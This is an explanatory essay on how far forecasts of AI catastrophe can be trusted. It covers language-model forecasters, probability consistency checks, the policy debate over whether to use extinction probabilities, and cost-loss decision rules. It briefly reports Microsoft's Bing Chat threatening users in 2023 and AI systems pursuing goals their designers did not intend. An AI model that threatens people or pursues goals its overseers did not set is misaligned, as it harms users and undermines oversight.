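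Lee and colleagues used an epidemic simulator to test forecasts of what would happen if someone intervened. They told the models that 25%, 50% or 90% of a population would receive a vaccine on day 21 and asked how many people would later become infected. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and the more capable models generally did better.

The vaccination test was easier in some important ways. The models had a figure for the vaccine's effect (a 95% reduction in the chance of infection per exposure), and epidemics follow well-known equations, so a baseline that ignored the vaccine was easy to beat. In FreeCiv, the models had to infer how one fact about a complicated game related to another. Forecasts about AI policy seem closer to the FreeCiv test, since no one has a reliable equation for how a safety law affects the chance of catastrophe.

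Alexander reports that about a year before his article, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. A record on ordinary questions may therefore overstate how well an AI system can forecast the later steps of a chain.

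### Checks that need no outcomes

A tester can find some errors before any question resolves by checking whether related forecasts obey the laws of probability. Suppose a forecaster gives 20%, 10% and 5% for the steps in the chain above but 1% for the whole sequence. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives 0.1%, a tenth of the forecast for the whole sequence, so at least one of the four forecasts must be wrong by a factor of about 1.8 (the fourth root of ten) or more.

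A critic who could bet at the forecaster's odds would make a guaranteed profit. The critic sells the forecaster a bet that pays €1,000 if the whole sequence happens, for €10, the forecaster's stated price. The critic then bets €1 on the theft at 20%, which returns €5 if it happens, bets that €5 on the release at 10%, and bets the resulting €50 on mass death at 5%. If every step happens, the critic wins €1,000, which covers the payment to the forecaster. If any step fails, the critic owes nothing. Either way, the critic keeps €9. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book, and forecasts are coherent if they don't allow one.

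*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by the size of this guaranteed profit. It applies ten checks to AI models, including whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% and whether the probabilities of the steps in a chain multiply to the probability given for the whole chain. The reasoning model o1-mini failed the chain check on 30% of the question sets built from forecasting-site questions and 54% of those built from news articles.

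More consistent models also tended to have better Brier scores. For the check on a single conditional probability, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.92 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.71 on the news questions. But for the check on an event and its opposite, it was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. Paleka and colleagues tested only a few models and note that stronger models may simply do better at both. They released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, and testers can use these checks years before the outcomes are known.

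Newer models handle simple cases better. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested reliably understood events that exclude or imply one another. Models have more trouble with combinations of events. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about future share prices and found that a bettor could exploit inconsistencies in the forecasts for a guaranteed profit of 0.2% to 20% of the money staked. In a further test, one model became more inconsistent when questions about two shares together were added. Forecasts for a chain combine events in the same way, so they are worth checking for errors.

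Removing the inconsistencies does not necessarily make the forecasts accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks and saw no reliable improvement in its Brier score. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on forecasts by GPT-5.1. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking another model to reconcile them also removed every inconsistency the researchers measured, but made the score 4% worse. The most accurate method used a model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast. It improved the score by 9.3% but left some inconsistencies in place. Without the reasoning, the improvement was 2.7%.

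Forecasts can be coherent and still all be wrong. Suppose the true probabilities of the three steps are 40%, 30% and 25%, so the whole sequence has a probability of 3%. One forecaster gives 20%, 10% and 5% for the steps and 0.1% for the sequence. Another gives 60%, 50% and 40%, and 12% for the sequence. In both sets, the step probabilities multiply exactly to the total, but the first total is 30 times too low and the second is four times too high.

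## How much a short track record should count in a decision

Governments must make decisions about AI long before any forecaster can answer the 1,200 or more questions needed to show that a 1% forecast is right to within a factor of two. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should disregard the published probabilities. Others reply that even a poorly supported probability can improve a decision. How much a forecast's accuracy matters depends largely on the decision, because some choices are the same whether the risk is 0.4% or 3%.

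### The argument for setting the numbers aside

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that a government must be able to explain its restrictions to the people it restricts, and should not limit their freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A tipster at a horse race need not give reasons, but a government that restricts the release of AI models because of a forecast has to explain the forecast, and the explanation has to come from the forecaster.

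They recognise three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can count how often similar events have happened, as car insurers do; derive the probability from a theory both sides accept; or point to a good track record.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI can't rely on similar past events, an established theory or forecasters' track records. Forecasters have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but these comparisons don't show whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. There is also no theory like the physics of asteroid impacts. Some researchers estimate how much computation a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates don't address loss of control. Skill at forecasting elections may not extend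 to unprecedented events, and Narayanan and Kapoor's thought experiment on scores suggests that a track record would not expose a forecaster who exaggerates tiny risks.

They conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities, particularly policies that restrict AI development. They do not object to the forecasts as research or as an aid to private companies. In their view, governments should instead choose policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, gives examples such as early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and compulsory reporting of harmful incidents.

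In a footnote to the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They discuss why forecasters might overestimate the risk but not why forecasters might underestimate it, on the grounds that advocates of restrictions rely on high estimates. They take a more graded position in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but want stronger justification for measures that respond to harms nobody has yet seen, restrict people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypass the normal lawmaking process.

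### Replies to the argument

The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, rejects the principle about justification. He argues that it would invalidate a large share of existing law, and that governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. He prefers a "maximin" rule, under which a government facing a real but unmeasured chance of catastrophe picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The government doesn't need a precise forecast to do this, but it does need to know which policy that is. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction, so they and Tokson could apply the same rule and choose opposite policies.

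Demanding strong evidence before acting can also prevent anyone from collecting it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. The paper recommends that governments start with rules that produce evidence. *AI as Normal Technology*, which takes the other side of the debate, also recommends policies for gathering evidence. Compulsory incident reports would also provide more resolved questions for testing forecasters.

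Tokson also argues that human extinction from AI has useful precedents. He divides it into the development of extremely capable AI, the failure to align it with human goals, and the extinction of a species displaced by a more capable one. Each part has some precedent. AI already outperforms people at chess and Go, existing systems have pursued goals their designers didn't intend, and humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each part and multiply the estimates. The precedents help with this, but they leave a very wide range of possible answers, and the product has the usual weaknesses of a chain of conditional forecasts.

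A more philosophical objection is that a probability can be meaningful without a reference class. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* compares a fair coin with one biased towards an unknown side. The chance of heads is 50% for both, although we know much more about the first coin. On this view, a probability describes the balance between outcomes without indicating how much evidence supports it. People can therefore state a lightly held opinion as a number, and "5%" is clearer than "unlikely".

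Narayanan and Kapoor say they "largely agree" with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities. They object that current forecasts of AI extinction are too unreliable and poorly justified to use in policy, though they say this could change in theory. The remaining dispute is about how much weight a poorly supported probability deserves. Alexander's coin examples don't settle it, because a decision-maker also needs to know how much evidence supports a probability, for instance when deciding whether to act now or wait for more evidence.

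Officials who reject the published numbers will still act on some view of the risk. If they leave AI development unrestricted because the danger seems remote, they are relying on an unstated estimate that nobody can score. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have a rough estimate of their own. When the head of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, they commented that this was about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which implies that they would apply the word to a figure near 0.015%.

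Doubts about forecasts of AI risk also apply to claims that restrictions would increase that risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, asked how anyone so uncertain about the risk could be confident that restrictions would increase it. He agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high. This seems right, since a policy chosen only because it works well at negligible risk has not been shown to be robust.

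The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss a risk. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so harmful, and Price thinks wrongly dismissing an extinction risk is far worse. The decision should take into account both the lives people would lose without necessary restrictions, which Price emphasises, and the freedom they would lose through needless ones, which Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise.

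### When two forecasts lead to the same action

Weather forecasters have a simple way to weigh such costs, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to work by Ångström in 1922. Suppose protection costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* if the event happens. Someone who protects pays *C* in every case. Someone who doesn't will lose *pL* on average, where *p* is the probability of the event. Protection is therefore worthwhile when

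*p* > *C* / *L*

*Decisions, decisions…!*, by Palmer and Richardson, gives an example in which protection costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. In that case, the user of a forecast should act whenever the forecast probability is above 10%.

Suppose a safety measure would prevent €1 trillion of losses from an AI catastrophe. One forecaster puts the chance of the catastrophe at 0.4% and another at 3%, roughly the XPT medians for extinction by 2100. If the measure costs €2 billion, it is worth buying when the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2%. The expected benefit is €4 billion on the lower forecast and €30 billion on the higher, so the measure is worth buying on either. A longer track record is needed for this decision only if the true risk might be less than half the lower forecast.

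If the measure costs €10 billion, the threshold is 1%, which lies between the two forecasts. Buying the measure would lose €6 billion on average if 0.4% is right and gain €20 billion if 3% is right. The decision-maker can still choose without knowing which is right, by averaging the forecasts. Giving the higher one a weight of *w* puts the risk at 0.4% + 2.6% × *w*, which exceeds 1% when *w* is above 23%. Someone who finds the two forecasters equally credible would put the risk at 1.7% and buy the measure.

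A short track record could reverse that choice. Starting from even odds, evidence favoring the lower forecast by just over 3.3 to 1 would bring the average below 1%. If the forecasters had disagreed as widely on other independent questions, 46 questions that resolved without an event would provide that much evidence, but a single event would outweigh all 46.

Waiting for certainty would be worth at most €3 billion in this example, because there is a 50% chance that the lower forecast is correct, in which case waiting would save €6 billion. Waiting is worth less if the catastrophe could happen in the meantime. A government might instead buy part of the protection now and add to it as evidence arrives, as bank supervisors do when they raise capital requirements in steps.

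The threshold is only as reliable as the estimates of cost and benefit used to calculate it. Suppose there is a one in three chance that the €2 billion measure backfires and adds as much risk as it would otherwise remove. Its expected benefit then falls by two-thirds, the threshold rises from 0.2% to 0.6%, and the two forecasts no longer support the same decision. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about restrictions therefore matter even to someone who accepts the cost-loss rule. They also doubt that anyone can put a price on an illegitimate loss of freedom, but a government that refuses to do so still has to decide how much risk it would accept to avoid that loss.

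People can also become less likely to follow warnings as false alarms accumulate. Roulston and Smith (2004) added this effect to the cost-loss rule and found that the best threshold for issuing a warning can then be higher than *C*/*L*. If warnings were issued on accurate forecasts of 1%, about 99 in 100 would be false alarms.

Some realistic estimates of the value of preventing catastrophe suggest that many measures would be worth their cost on either forecast. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* values an American life at $7 million and discounts future benefits by 3% a year. If the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimated, removing one hundredth of that risk would be worth $10.5 billion to the US government. If the risk is 3%, as the AI experts estimated, the same proportional reduction would be worth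 about $83 billion. The choice of forecast affects whether such a measure is worthwhile only if its cost lies between those two amounts.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) models a single extinction risk at the end of a ten-year period. He assumes that spending can eliminate at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that avoidable part. Under these assumptions, a risk of 1% justifies spending 15.8% of GDP every year, and a risk of 0.5% justifies 8.3%. By his formula, a forecast of 0.4% would justify about 6% of GDP, and a forecast of 3% about 27%. Both forecasts would support a very large programme, but the higher one would justify spending nearly five times as much.

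Jones's formula gives zero spending when the ten-year risk is below about 0.24%. The XPT medians for extinction by 2050 are on either side of that level, at 0.03% for superforecasters and 1.1% for AI experts, though they cover 28 years instead of ten. A better track record could therefore greatly affect decisions about the nearer risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that cost-benefit analysis can make preventing extinction everyone's top priority if it assigns unlimited value to possible future people. Jones gives those people no value in the main results. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to make the case for preventing catastrophes.

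### What 50 or 500 questions would change

Trust in a single forecaster can also grow gradually. Suppose a client wants to know how often events happen when this forecaster gives them a 1% chance. Before seeing any record, the client assigns probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% to true rates of 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%. The client's average estimate is 2.07%, about twice the forecast. The average is higher than the forecast because a rate ten times the forecast is nine percentage points above it, while an equally likely rate ten times lower is only 0.9 points below it.

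To update these beliefs, the client multiplies the probability of each rate by the chance of the observed record at that rate, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. For example, the chance that 50 independent questions all resolve without an event is 95% if the true rate is 0.1%, 61% if it is 1%, and 0.5% if it is 10%.

| Record on questions forecast at 1% | Chance that the true rate is 1% | Chance that it is 3% or more | Estimate for the next such event |
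|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 30% | 2.07% |
| 50 questions, no events | 44% | 8% | 0.79% |
| 50 questions, 1 event | 55% | 32% | 1.62% |
| 500 questions, no events | 2% | under 0.1% | 0.20% |
| 500 questions, 5 events | 96% | 0.5% | 0.98% |
| 500 questions, 15 events | 0.3% | 99.7% | 2.99% |

Fifty questions without an event hardly change the client's belief that the true rate is 1%, but they make the highest rates the client considered possible much less likely. This lowers the estimate from 2.07% to 0.79%. A client with an action threshold of 1% would therefore buy protection before seeing this record and decline it afterwards. If one of the 50 questions had ended in an event, the estimate would have stayed above the threshold.

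Five hundred questions can nearly settle the matter only if they are independent. With a correlation of 0.02, they would give about as much information as 46 independent questions, so the client should expect results close to those in the rows for 50.

The client must also decide whether the record is relevant to AI catastrophe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is, and otherwise the original beliefs still apply. After 500 questions with five events, the probability of an AI catastrophe given a 1% forecast would be 0.98% if the record is relevant and 2.07% if it isn't, which averages to about 1.5%. More questions of the same kind would hardly change that average, so evidence about relevance would be more useful than a longer record.

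The starting beliefs in this example are invented, and a client with different ones would reach different estimates. Jackson and colleagues describe how a similar method could update AI risk models with results from capability tests and real incidents, but note that well-calibrated starting values are hard to get from experts. Stating the starting values at least lets others see how much the final estimate depends on those values.

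The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows the danger of reading too much into a short record. Casper and colleagues report that the shuttle's nine earlier successful launches contributed to the neglect of safety warnings. According to Price, NASA's managers had aimed for a failure risk of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Even at the engineers' rate, nine launches in a row had a 91% chance of succeeding, so the successes favoured the managers' figure by only about 1.09 to 1.

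### Model error and very small risks

A forecast of one in a billion can be low enough to rule out nearly any precaution, but only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate the risk given by an argument from the risk that remains if the argument is wrong. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

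P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

In their example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The risk from a flawed argument alone is then one in a million, so the total risk is about 1,000 times the reported figure. However small the reported figure is, the total risk cannot be lower than the product of those two chances.

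The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider with about 30 steps in its argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. Two researchers found a gap in the safety analysis after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis left out the fact that only surviving observers can look back on a safe past.

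The possibility that a safety argument is flawed puts a floor under the risk, and that floor can be far higher than the stated figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a one in a million chance of disaster, the total risk is about one in ten billion, and the stated figure contributes practically nothing to it.

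When the stated risk is almost zero, a flaw in the argument could hide a much higher risk, but the true risk can't be much lower. Ord and colleagues also apply the correction to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the risk is still about one in ten million, or 100 times the reported figure.

By the same calculation, doubt about the reasoning behind a forecast changes the lowest AI forecasts most, proportionally. Someone who accepts the XPT superforecasters' 0.0001% for extinction by 2030, but sees a 10% chance that the AI experts' 0.02% is right instead, should estimate about 0.002%, some 20 times higher. For 2100, giving the experts' forecast the same 10% chance raises the superforecasters' 0.38% only to 0.64%. The lowest forecasts would also need the longest track records to confirm.

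A decision-maker should not add this correction if the forecaster has already made it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a forecaster who allows for model error has to guess both how likely the model is to be wrong and how large the risk would be if it is. They take this as further evidence that the forecasts are guesses. For the same reason, the floor is also a guess, but a rough floor can be enough to show that nobody should rely on a figure of one in a million.

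The floor also doesn't justify precautions against everything. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world. There is no plausible way for that to happen, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two possibilities cancel out. But people have described how an AI catastrophe could happen, and Price adds that the probabilities claimed for it are far from tiny.

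Several independent arguments can support a lower risk estimate than one argument can. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider combined three arguments, so that if one failed, the next could still support the conclusion that the collider was safe. Forecasters of AI catastrophe can try to do the same, but they read one another's estimates and often share assumptions about how AI will develop, so a flaw in one forecast may well be present in the others.
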